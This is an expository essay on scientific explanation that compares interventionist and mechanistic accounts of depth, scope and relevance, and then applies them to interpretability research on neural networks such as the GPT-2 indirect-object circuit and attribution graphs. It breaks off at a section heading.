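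### Interventions and what-if questions

An *intervention* on X is a change to X that affects an outcome Y only through X. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate the idea with the height of a plant:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where Y is the height, X₁ is the amount of water the plant receives, X₂ is the amount of fertilizer, a₁ and a₂ are constants, and U stands for unknown sources of error. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, the plant would have been about 6 centimetres taller with another three litres of water. A gardener can test this by adding water and leaving everything else alone. Using a high-pressure hose that damages the plant would not count as an intervention on the amount of water, because the force of the jet affects the height separately.

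On this account, an explanation lets people answer *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*, such as how tall the plant would have grown with less fertilizer. A *testing intervention* is one that should change the outcome if the equation is right. An equation that holds under no testing interventions explains nothing, and one that holds under a few explains a little.

The equation doesn't have to hold for any other plant. Hitchcock and Woodward explicitly allow that other systems of the same type may break the generalization. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward also accepts generalizations that have exceptions or hold only in a limited region and period. He argues in *Law and Explanation in Biology* that explanatory generalizations in biology must be invariant but need not meet most of the other usual criteria for laws.

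Asking what would have happened to this plant with more water is different from asking what happens to other plants that get more water. A generalization can hold across other cases and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. Barometers everywhere fall before storms, so someone can use a barometer they have never seen before to forecast the weather. But pushing its needle down won't bring a storm, because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

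An equation may explain one fact without explaining another. In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure (p), volume (V) and temperature (T) of an amount of gas (n), where R is a constant. If the pressure stays about the same, warming the gas from 20 to 60 degrees Celsius increases its volume by about 14 per cent, while stopping at 40 degrees would have increased it by only 7 per cent. The law therefore helps explain why the balloon popped. It doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. A constitutive explanation of the expansion has to include facts about the molecules.

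### Depth without wider scope

Some explanations that pass this minimum are better than others. Hitchcock and Woodward call the better ones *deeper* and argue that depth comes from invariance. In their view, depth depends on how well a generalization still holds when the object being explained changes, not on how many other objects it covers.

In the bimetallic thermostat described earlier, the free end of the strip moves 0.034 millimetres for every degree. This rule fails if someone fits a longer strip, but the full strip equation still holds. The equation therefore gives a deeper explanation, even if this is the only such thermostat in the world.

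Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. Besides holding under a wider range of changes, it may give more accurate values within the same range, or depend less on how someone makes the change. The plant equation is weak on this last point because it ignores when the plant is watered. Pouring a season's supply on the plant on the last day will not make it much taller. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water would be deeper.

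They think the most fundamental improvement is to turn a background condition into a variable, as the full strip equation does with length. According to Galileo's law of falling bodies, an object falls about 4.9t² metres in t seconds. The figure 4.9 depends on the Earth's mass and radius, which are not variables in the law. Newton's laws include both as variables, so they show what Galileo's law depends on and give the right answer on Mars, where a fall of 4.9 metres takes about 1.6 seconds instead of one.

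Newton's laws also apply to more objects than Galileo's law does, which may be why people so often attribute the improvement to wide scope. Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish wide scope from better explanation by joining Galileo's law to a law about gases. The combined law has wider scope than either half, but it explains why a stone took three seconds to fall no better than Galileo's law alone, because the part about gases includes nothing that affects the stone.

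Their other examples further separate scope from invariance. Microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. This generalization has about as wide a scope as possible, but it is unclear whether any intervention could test it. They also imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans and the other in only one species of snail. The generalizations that describe the two circuits might hold under exactly the same interventions. If so, Hitchcock and Woodward see no reason to say that the widespread circuit gives the deeper explanation, although an account based on unification seems to imply that it does.

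If explanations are for showing what an outcome depends on, facts about human brains add nothing to an explanation of the snail's behaviour, because that behaviour doesn't depend on them. A unificationist who disagrees has to give explanation some further aim, such as unification itself.

Others accept the interventionist approach but disagree about how to measure depth. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, argues that a deeper explanation identifies a larger set of circumstances that would leave the outcome unchanged. By this measure, an engineer deepens the explanation of when the thermostat switches by discovering that neither humidity nor the boiler's age affects it. We can apply both measures to a single device, so neither gives a model credit just for fitting more devices.

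Hitchcock and Woodward also point out that a deeper theory with more variables may match the data less closely than a simple equation fitted to one kind of case. A gardener who only wants to know how much to water this year's beans may do better with such an equation than with a theory of plant physiology.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Interventions show what an outcome depends on, but a constitutive explanation also has to identify the parts that produce it. Craver's test for this is *mutual manipulability*. A part of a system is a component of the mechanism for some behaviour if both of these are true:

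- intervening on the part can change the behaviour of the whole;
- intervening on the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does.

Auditory neuroscientists routinely do both kinds of experiment. For example, silencing the owl's timing nucleus with lidocaine changed how cells further along the pathway responded to sounds. In the other direction, researchers play the owl a sound, which sets the whole system going, and record how the activity of cells in the nucleus changes.

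A component must pass the test in both directions. Warming a room sets the thermostat to work and also changes the colour of a heat-sensitive sticker on its front, but painting over the sticker has no effect on the heating, so the sticker is not a component. The mains supply of an electronic thermostat fails in the other direction. Cutting it stops the thermostat from working, but warming the room doesn't change the supply, so the supply is a condition that the mechanism needs and not one of its working parts.

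The second condition is hard to interpret because it is unclear how anyone could intervene on the behaviour of a whole except by intervening on its parts. If altering a part counted as altering the whole, every part that met the first condition would trivially meet the second. Franklin-Hall avoids this by reading the second condition as a claim about inputs. An experimenter supplies the input that normally sets off the behaviour, such as a sound or a warm room, and checks whether the part's output changes. On this reading, the condition distinguishes components from stickers and power supplies, but she argues that it still allows some bad explanations.

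### Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons

Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. According to the textbook explanation, the incoming neurotransmitter binds to receptors and opens channels in the membrane. Sodium enters and changes the voltage, which opens more channels further along. At the far end, calcium enters, and small packets of neurotransmitter fuse with the membrane and release their contents.

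Franklin-Hall then describes three bad models of the same neuron. In one, incoming neurotransmitter makes the membrane vibrate, and calcium enters after the vibration. She stipulates that the vibration always occurs but has no effect on what follows. Another describes the position and movement of every atom. The most troublesome one divides the neuron into four chunks of equal length. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the state of the next, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter.

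Interventions can show that the vibration model gets the cause wrong, because calcium would still enter if an experimenter could damp the vibration without disturbing anything else. Franklin-Hall thinks it perfectly reasonable for mechanists to rely on Woodward's account of causation here, but notes that it is not their own. She is harsher on mechanists who say that causes are whatever engages in "activities", because they offer no general account of what counts as an activity.

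The quarter-neurons cannot be dismissed in this way, because each chunk affects the next. They also pass the mutual manipulability test. Altering a chunk can change whether the neuron releases neurotransmitter, and exposing the whole neuron to neurotransmitter changes what each chunk does.

By Craver's other standards, components should exist under normal conditions, and scientists should be able to detect them with independent methods and use them to change other things. Quarter-neurons meet all three standards. Craver also says components should have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall considers requiring a part's relevant properties to be stable wherever the neuron as a whole works. But a quarter of a neuron can pass on a signal for as long as the neuron works, so it meets that requirement too. Mechanists could demand the most stable parts of all, but this would lead them to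 the particles of physics, which they don't want. They could accept whatever parts scientists in the field use, but then they would be reporting scientists' judgements instead of explaining them. Franklin-Hall concludes that the mechanistic account is "a story half-told".

This is a good objection to treating mutual manipulability as a complete test, but it is less damaging if we compare the models by the what-if questions we can answer with them. For example, the textbook model predicts that the neuron would stop releasing neurotransmitter if a drug blocked its calcium channels. The model with four chunks doesn't include calcium, so we can't use it to predict the drug's effect. We can still use it to answer some what-if questions, so it is not worthless, but it is much shallower.

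Requiring wide scope would not have excluded the quarter-neuron model either. Almost any neuron can be divided into quarters, including neurons with different channels and neurotransmitters. The model therefore probably fits more cells than the textbook model does, and someone who judged the two by scope alone would choose the wrong one.

This reply means that mechanists need a reason to stop adding detail. If a model improves as it helps us answer more questions, a description of every atom should be the best model, since in principle we could use it to answer the most.

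### How a contrast decides what is relevant

Craver denies holding the "more details the better" view that Chirimuuta attributed to mechanists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points to his earlier remarks that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave details out.

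In 2020 Craver and Kaplan gave a more principled answer. They argued that only *relevant* details improve an explanation, and that what is relevant depends on the phenomenon. They treat the phenomenon as a contrast ("why this rather than that?") and count an explanation as complete if it includes everything relevant to that contrast.

Suppose someone asks why a bimetallic thermostat switches the heating off at 21 degrees rather than 19. The answer is the position of the electrical contact. The end of the strip moves about 0.07 millimetres between those temperatures, and somebody set the contact to break where the strip is at 21 degrees. If the question is why the heating switches off rather than running all day, the contact's exact position matters much less, and the answer has to mention that the two metals expand at different rates. The make of the screws and the position of each atom in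 the brass are irrelevant to both questions.

Beate Krickel and Matej Kohár agreed in 2021 that relevance depends on a contrast, but found three problems with this way of putting it. First, contrasts are odd things for a mechanism to produce. A thermostat switches off at 21 degrees, but "switching off at 21 rather than 19" doesn't seem to be a further event that its parts bring about. Second, one thermostat would need a separate mechanism for each contrast that anyone might think of. Third, it is unclear how a mechanism could be complete or incomplete, since only a description of it can leave something out.

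We can avoid all three problems by keeping one mechanism for the actual event and using the contrast only to decide what to say about it. Kohár and Krickel compare mechanisms by *edit distance*, a measure that computer scientists use for strings of letters. Turning "clock" into "block", for example, takes one edit. We can similarly compare the actual thermostat with a very similar one that switches off at 19 degrees. Only the position of the contact needs to change, so the explanation has to mention that position. The device chosen for comparison must be similar to the actual one. An electronic thermostat can also switch off at 19 degrees, but comparing the actual thermostat with it would make nearly every part look relevant.

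The comparison also suggests when to stop looking inside the parts. If two thermostats differ only in where the contact sits, nobody needs to describe the atoms of the strip. But if one fails because of a crack too small to see, an explanation of the failure has to describe the structure of the metal.

In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw apply this approach to Alzheimer's disease. At a given stage, some people with the disease have cognitive problems and others do not, even though their protein-level damage may be similar. Describing the proteins in more detail may therefore not explain the difference. One hypothesis is that the disease eventually overloads *hubs*, brain regions with unusually many connections.

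Yu and colleagues examined this idea in 2017 by measuring the brain's magnetic activity. They modelled each person's brain as a network of 90 regions, linking regions whose activity was synchronized in any of five frequency bands. The regions that are normally best connected, the hubs, were the most disrupted in patients, and patients whose usual hubs had become less central tended to have lower cognitive scores. If lost hubs make the difference, a model that describes only the connections could fully explain the contrast. As Krickel and colleagues acknowledge, the results are only correlations so far. Nobody has shown that restoring a hub would improve a patient's memory.

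Mechanists can use contrasts to answer the charge that they want every detail, but people still have to choose the contrasts. Someone could ask why a neuron's last quarter changed state rather than staying the same, and the model with four chunks would then contain much of what the answer needs. A person who asks a different question should expect a different answer, so this is not a serious objection to explanations of one system. But nobody can call a model complete without saying which contrast it explains.

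### How abstraction widens scope

A model stripped of irrelevant details often fits other systems too, so mechanists can explain wide scope without requiring it. Boone and Piccinini (2016) argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out a great deal. On their view, an explanation is still mechanistic when it abstracts to the components, causal powers and forms of organization that produce a phenomenon general enough to occur in many systems.

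Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defended a similar view in 2013, arguing that researchers can sometimes explain what a system does by describing how its parts are connected, while saying very little about the parts themselves.

The spread of disease is a simple example. If 1,000 people stand in a ring, each in contact with the five nearest people on either side, an infection that passes only between contacts needs 100 steps to reach the person opposite the first case. Adding a few contacts across the ring makes this path much shorter, even though nearly everyone still meets only their neighbours. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed in 1998 that many real networks have this "small-world" structure, with tight local clusters and short paths between distant members. They used it to explain how an infection that isn't very contagious can still cause a large epidemic. Power grids and airport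 networks can have the same structure.

The model of the ring is abstract, but it still supports interventions. A health officer can use it to predict that preventing a few long-distance contacts will slow an epidemic more than preventing the same number of contacts between neighbours. The officer can't use it to predict the effect of a vaccine, because it contains nothing about immunity. An abstract model can therefore omit whatever is irrelevant to the contrast without becoming less useful for the system it is meant to explain, but omitting anything else makes it less useful.

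### Does generality itself make an explanation better?

Clarke (2016), in *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*, argues that the many philosophers who think abstract explanations are better only appear to agree, because they have four different kinds of abstractness in mind. Each kind could be valued for several reasons, some much better than others.

In an example of Stephen Yablo's, a pigeon trained to peck at red cards pecks at a scarlet one. "Because the card was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card too. The better explanation is more abstract because it cites a less specific cause, and its advantage is greater invariance, but it still covers only one pigeon. A generalization about how all pigeons learn colours would be abstract in a different way, by covering more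 animals. The example therefore doesn't support the view that covering more animals makes an explanation better.

In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley doubts that omitting detail is a virtue at all. A common argument for omitting detail is that less detailed explanations apply to more events. For example, the temperature of a gas explains why it filled a balloon, and the same explanation works for many other balloons, whereas the exact speeds of the molecules would probably never recur. Bradley replies that the molecular explanation covers more events in another sense, because it also explains where each molecule ended up.

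His alternative is that explanations should be as informative as possible. He divides an explanation into a *basis*, a statement of what happened, and a *link*, a conditional that connects it to the outcome. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor. The most informative basis is "Bob coughed", since "someone coughed" omits who did it. The most informative link is "if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", since it covers everyone's coughs, whereas "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed" covers only his.

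Some general links are uninformative. Bradley compares "cyanide causes death" with a claim about poisons, where "poison" means anything that disturbs organisms in the relevant way. The claim about poisons covers many more substances but is less informative about each, because the definition already includes the effect. Some descriptions of shared mechanisms may have wide scope for the same reason. "Something in the thermostat switches off the heating when the room is warm enough" is true of every working thermostat, mainly because a thermostat is a device that does this.

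Bradley's view seems to offer some support for the improvement claim. "Every thermostat of this design obeys the equation" implies that this one does, but not vice versa, so the general statement is more informative. If more information always makes an explanation better, then wider scope does too.

Hitchcock and Woodward's combined law is also more informative than Galileo's law, yet it doesn't improve the explanation of the falling stone. Bradley could answer that it is still better to know more, since he derives the value of informative explanations from the value of informative beliefs in general. But that answer only gives us a reason to want to know about other thermostats, without giving us any reason to think this one was badly explained before. It fits the separate-good claim better than the improvement claim.

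Testing ten more thermostats could give an engineer more confidence in her explanation of the first one, but it wouldn't change the explanation itself.

### Explaining one system or merely fitting the data

If a model can be good while covering only one system, it may be hard to tell apart from a formula that somebody has adjusted to match a few observations. Hitchcock and Woodward show the difference with a doctored version of Galileo's law. They add a term that equals zero at a few chosen heights. With the heights 5, 10 and 20 metres, the doctored law is

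h + (h − 5)(h − 10)(h − 20) = 4.9t²

where h is the height in metres and t is the time in seconds. At each of the chosen heights it gives the same time as Galileo's law, so anyone who had dropped a ball only from those heights could not tell the two apart. But for a drop of 6 metres, it gives about 3.6 seconds instead of 1.1. For 15 metres the left-hand side is −235, so there is no possible time at all.

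The doctored law holds under some interventions, such as raising the ball from 5 metres to 10. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore require an explanatory generalization to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. A model that is right only at scattered points, even many of them, fails this requirement.

Predicting new observations is not enough either. The barometer may forecast next week's storms correctly, but it doesn't explain them. The model has to predict what happens when somebody changes something. Before anyone makes a thinner strip, an engineer can use the strip equation to calculate how far it would move. A table of the original strip's positions at 18, 20 and 22 degrees has the same scope, one device, but the engineer can't calculate the thinner strip's movement from it.

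A model may hold only within a small range, but its users need to know what that range is. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that philosophers who praise stable generalizations conflate two virtues, breadth and guidance. Breadth is how many circumstances a generalization holds in, and guidance is how well it helps people identify those circumstances. A narrow explanation can still provide good guidance. For example, "This equation holds between 0 and 60 degrees, for this strip" is more useful to a repairer than a vaguer statement about strips in general.

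### Five tests

Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, ends with a checklist for people who build models of brains. He thinks they have to simplify, because a model as complicated as the brain would be just as hard to understand. A similar checklist for an explanation of a single system needs only five items:

1. **A stated phenomenon.** The explanation says what the system does and what the alternative would have been, for example that an owl turns 30 degrees to the right rather than 20.
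2. **A stated range.** It says which system it describes and under what changes the model should hold. If the evidence comes from one gerbil, "mammals" is a guess.
3. **Relevant parts.** Changing each part changes the behaviour, and setting off the behaviour changes what the part does. Parts that make no difference to the contrast are left out.
4. **Untried interventions.** The model predicts the result of changes that nobody used in building it, and the predictions turn out to be right. In a neural network, removing a component is one such change.
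5. **Rival models.** Researchers have looked for a different mechanism that would produce the same data, and for an experiment on which the two disagree. A model that attributes the gerbil's internal delay to timed inhibition alone, for example, needs evidence against uneven travel times.

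## Explaining one circuit in one neural network

Researchers can test an explanation of one trained network more thoroughly than an explanation of one animal, because they can read and change every number inside the network. One of the most studied cases is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how this circuit completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. GPT-2 small is tiny compared with current models, but researchers still test new methods on this circuit, so its weak points are well documented.

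A language model gives every possible next word a score called a *logit*, and a higher score makes the word more likely. Wang and colleagues measured the *logit difference*, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. They generated 100,000 sentences by filling in names, places and objects in 15 templates, and the difference averaged 3.56. That makes the right name about 35 (e^3.56) times as likely as the wrong one.

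### How the circuit picks "Mary"

At each word, an attention head gives different weights to the words up to that point and copies information mainly from those with the most weight. Researchers say that the head *attends* to those words. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12, and the circuit contains 26 of them. Sixteen do most of the work in the example:

1. At "went", the word after the first "John", two *previous token heads* record that the word before was "John".
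2. At the second "John", three *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John", and four *induction heads* attend to "went", where the previous token heads left their record. Both groups produce a signal that "John" is a repeat, together with the position of the first "John".
3. At the last word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on. It lowers the attention that the next group gives to either "John".
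4. Also at "to", three *name mover heads* attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the output. With little attention left for "John", they mostly copy "Mary".

Together these heads seem to follow a simple algorithm, which is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains.

Of the other ten heads, two are *negative name mover heads*, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The remaining eight are *backup name mover heads*, which normally contribute little but take over if someone disables the name movers.

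### Swapping and removing activations

A component's *activation* is the set of numbers it outputs for a given input. In *activation patching*, researchers run a network on two inputs, insert a component's activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with a version that used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. If a head helps pick out "Mary", replacing its activation with the one from the three-name version should lower the logit difference.

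A change to one head normally spreads through many later heads, so it is hard to tell what the head does directly. The researchers therefore introduced *path patching*, which passes on the swapped activation only along chosen routes and holds the other heads at their original values. They started at the output and worked backwards. Swapping the direct contributions of three late heads greatly reduced the logit difference, and they identified these heads as the name movers. Next they looked for heads that affected where the name movers attended and found the S-inhibition heads. They then looked for heads that affected the S-inhibition heads.

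Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers ran further experiments on each group of heads. To check that the name movers copy names, for example, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

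The most informative swaps concerned the S-inhibition heads. Do these heads pass on the name "John" or the place where it first occurred? The researchers gave them activations from sentences in which one kind of information was misleading and the other was not. The resulting logit differences approximately fitted

logit difference = 2.31 × P + 0.99 × N

where P is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and N is 1 if the information about the name is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it concerns the other name. If both are reversed, the equation gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model then strongly preferred "John". The heads pass on both kinds of information, but position matters more. This is a small example of invariance within a single network.

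To test the whole circuit, the researchers had to remove everything outside it. They used *mean ablation*, which replaces each activation with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name is repeated. They chose this over setting each component's output to zero (*zero ablation*) because later components may depend on the usual output, and zero ablation gave noisy results.

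### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria.

*Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task. With every other head removed, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original difference.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the network to perform similarly when researchers remove the same heads from both. Suppose a network has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A description of only one would be faithful but incomplete, because removing that circuit would leave none of the described heads, while the network could still do the task with the other. Similarly, when the researchers removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, which is how they discovered the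 backup heads.

The full circuit did well when the researchers removed heads at random or one group at a time, but badly when they used a search procedure to find the most damaging combinations. In the worst case, the circuit and the network differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. The damaging combinations mixed heads from different groups, and the researchers could not say what these combinations had in common.

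*Minimality* means that no head is superfluous. For every head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the original value. This threshold is low, and some heads only just met it.

A stripped-down circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, matched the full network's performance about as well as the 26-head circuit did, but removing heads at random quickly showed that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found all the parts.

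### The circuit as a narrow explanation

One test of an explanation of a single system is how well it states the phenomenon, and this circuit's phenomenon is stated unusually well. The logit difference measures how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John", and the circuit explains that contrast. It doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all. On average, GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49 per cent, and most of the rest goes to words other than the two names.

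Wang and colleagues are careful to limit their explanation to one model instance and 15 templates, with the first two names in either order. People who cite the circuit as "how language models identify indirect objects" extend the explanation beyond that range.

The heads mostly qualify as relevant parts, because removing them changes the output and giving the model a suitable sentence changes what they do. The trouble is that the circuit leaves out GPT-2 small's *MLPs*, layers of simple units that process each word position separately. The model still did the task well after the removal of almost any one of these layers, but it failed when all of them after the first were removed. The MLPs might be a background condition, like the thermostat's mains supply, or they might be working parts that nobody has described yet.

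To test the circuit on an untried intervention, the researchers used it to design sentences that should confuse the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They added a short sentence about Mary between the two clauses, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John had no such effect, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The prediction was only partly right, because the simple algorithm gives no answer when both names are repeated, yet the model still chose correctly in most cases. The researchers also admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

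A circuit should also account for the model's mistakes, but an average score hides whether it does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests for this with 60,000 indirect-object prompts, on which the model makes 640 errors. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on about 99 per cent of these prompts and explain none of its errors. The paper therefore scores agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and searches for more heads to add to the known circuit.

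### Over which inputs does it hold?

An explanation of a circuit in one network may hold for all the network's inputs, for one kind of sentence or for a single prompt, so naming the network doesn't fully specify the explanation's scope. Similarly, a model of an owl's circuit may work for broadband noise and fail for pure tones. The question of which inputs an explanation covers is more pressing for language models because their inputs are so varied.

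In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied the sentences in which both names are repeated. In one variant they added "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink. In another they added one more sentence about Mary, so that her name appeared three times. They generated 200 prompts of each kind, measured the logit difference for the whole network and for the original circuit alone, and then searched for a new circuit for each variant.

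| Times "Mary" occurs | Whole network | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the network on the new sentences. With three occurrences of "Mary", the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the network's. The circuit therefore no longer describes the network, since a faithful circuit would get worse as the network does.

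Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers test circuits. In the original circuit, the duplicate token heads can detect repetition only at the second "John", because Wang and colleagues found that no other word mattered there. Testing the circuit alone cuts all the other routes, so the circuit cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated. It therefore always suppresses "John" and gets the right answer. In the intact network, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names. This way of testing guaranteed the right answer, and no one could have noticed this with the original sentences, because only "John" occurs twice in them.

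They repeated the path patching from the beginning to find out how the network handles these sentences. The same 26 heads mattered, and no new ones did. The new circuits keep all 110 connections of the original circuit and add 10 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. They reproduce 77 and 78 per cent of the network's logit difference, compared with 90 per cent for the original circuit on the original sentences.

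They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is a fair description of the heads, which do much the same jobs in all three formats. It is much less true of the algorithm, which has to change from "discard repeated names" to something like "give repeated names less attention, some more than others". It is only partly clear why some repeated names lose more attention than others. One previous token head attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". The variants also closely resemble the original sentences, so the experiment extends the circuit's known range only slightly.

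Even within the original format, one circuit may be an average of several. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) developed a way to trace a circuit from a single run on a single prompt. For each head, their method looks for the smallest set of incoming signals whose removal would stop the head attending where it does. The circuits they traced in GPT-2 small fell into distinct clusters according to the order of the names, and heads in different clusters received different signals. Across indirect-object prompts in four languages, models reused the same components, but the signals often differed between languages.

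So researchers can be right that the same heads are at work in every prompt and still miss differences in what those heads do. A description of the simulated lobster circuits' shared wiring has the same limitation. A diagram of 26 heads has wide scope over inputs partly because it leaves out the signals.

### Explaining a single prompt

The narrowest explanations cover one network and one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives many of these for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Individual units in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a *replacement model* with 30 million units, called *features*, that are each rarely active and easier to label. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas.

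For a given prompt, they use the replacement model to draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how active features contribute to each other and to the output. They prune the graph to its most important parts and group related features by hand. The replacement model doesn't match the original model exactly, so the graph also contains *error nodes*, which make up the difference and which nobody can interpret.

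In their introductory example, Claude has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates at the same time. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

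This answers "why Austin rather than Sacramento?" well, and the swap could have shown that the explanation was wrong. However, it shows only that the model used this route for this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and say they cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. In another example, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, before the model began the second line, which ends with that word. They found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model sometimes fails to plan or their tools sometimes fail to detect planning.

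The researchers report other limits too. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does. Some of the tests are also weaker than they look, because when the researchers change a feature, they hold everything up to a certain layer at chosen values, which guarantees that some effects will match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

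The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show what information the heads moved but not why the heads attended to one word rather than another. For the sentence about Mary and John, the indirect-object circuit explains little besides why certain heads attend to "Mary". A graph of that sentence could take this attention as given. Neither kind of explanation contains the other, although the circuit covers thousands of sentences and the graph covers only one.

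Researchers have begun to extend these graphs beyond single prompts. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand, and applies the method to a set of questions about state capitals. Automating the grouping should make it less subjective, and using a set of questions lets researchers check whether one description holds for all of them.

### When several explanations fit

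A more serious objection, separate from scope, is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, and researchers may report the first one they find. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

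They trained very small networks so that they could check every possibility. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it in steps. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and then whether either holds. The results always agree, but the intermediate steps differ, so a network could presumably be following one method and not the other.

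The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried both of the usual strategies:

- **Find the circuit first, then interpret it.** They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings for each circuit, or 45,543 in all.
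- **Choose an algorithm first, then look for it in the network.** They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose values matched the intermediate steps. To count as a match, changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network had to give the same output every time. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, probably because it left fewer neurons idle.

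The most relaxed of the several replies that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they don't consider this a serious problem. The reply is reasonable if the rival explanations predict the same result for every intervention. If they predict different results for even one, researchers should carry out that intervention instead of treating the explanations as equally good.

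Researchers could instead prefer the simplest explanation. In these experiments, simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one, and it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it uses one more neuron. A third suggestion is to tighten the criteria, for example by requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify omitting any component. A fourth is to ask for several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one criterion.

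It is also possible that the problem occurs only in toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think that anyone who makes this claim should show why the problem disappears in larger networks. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

The multiple explanations seem to come partly from describing neurons as logic gates. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if we count anything above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. Both readings are consistent with its activations, but "it adds its inputs" describes the neuron better than either, so they are more like two coarse descriptions of the same part than rival hypotheses.

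This doesn't explain why so many different sub-networks can compute XOR alone. The test is weak because it shows only whether a sub-network is *sufficient* once the rest of the network is removed. A sub-network that can compute XOR alone may not be what computes it in the intact network. If two sub-networks both contribute, as in the example of two identical circuits, a complete explanation includes both, and they don't conflict.

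### Two circuits for the indirect object

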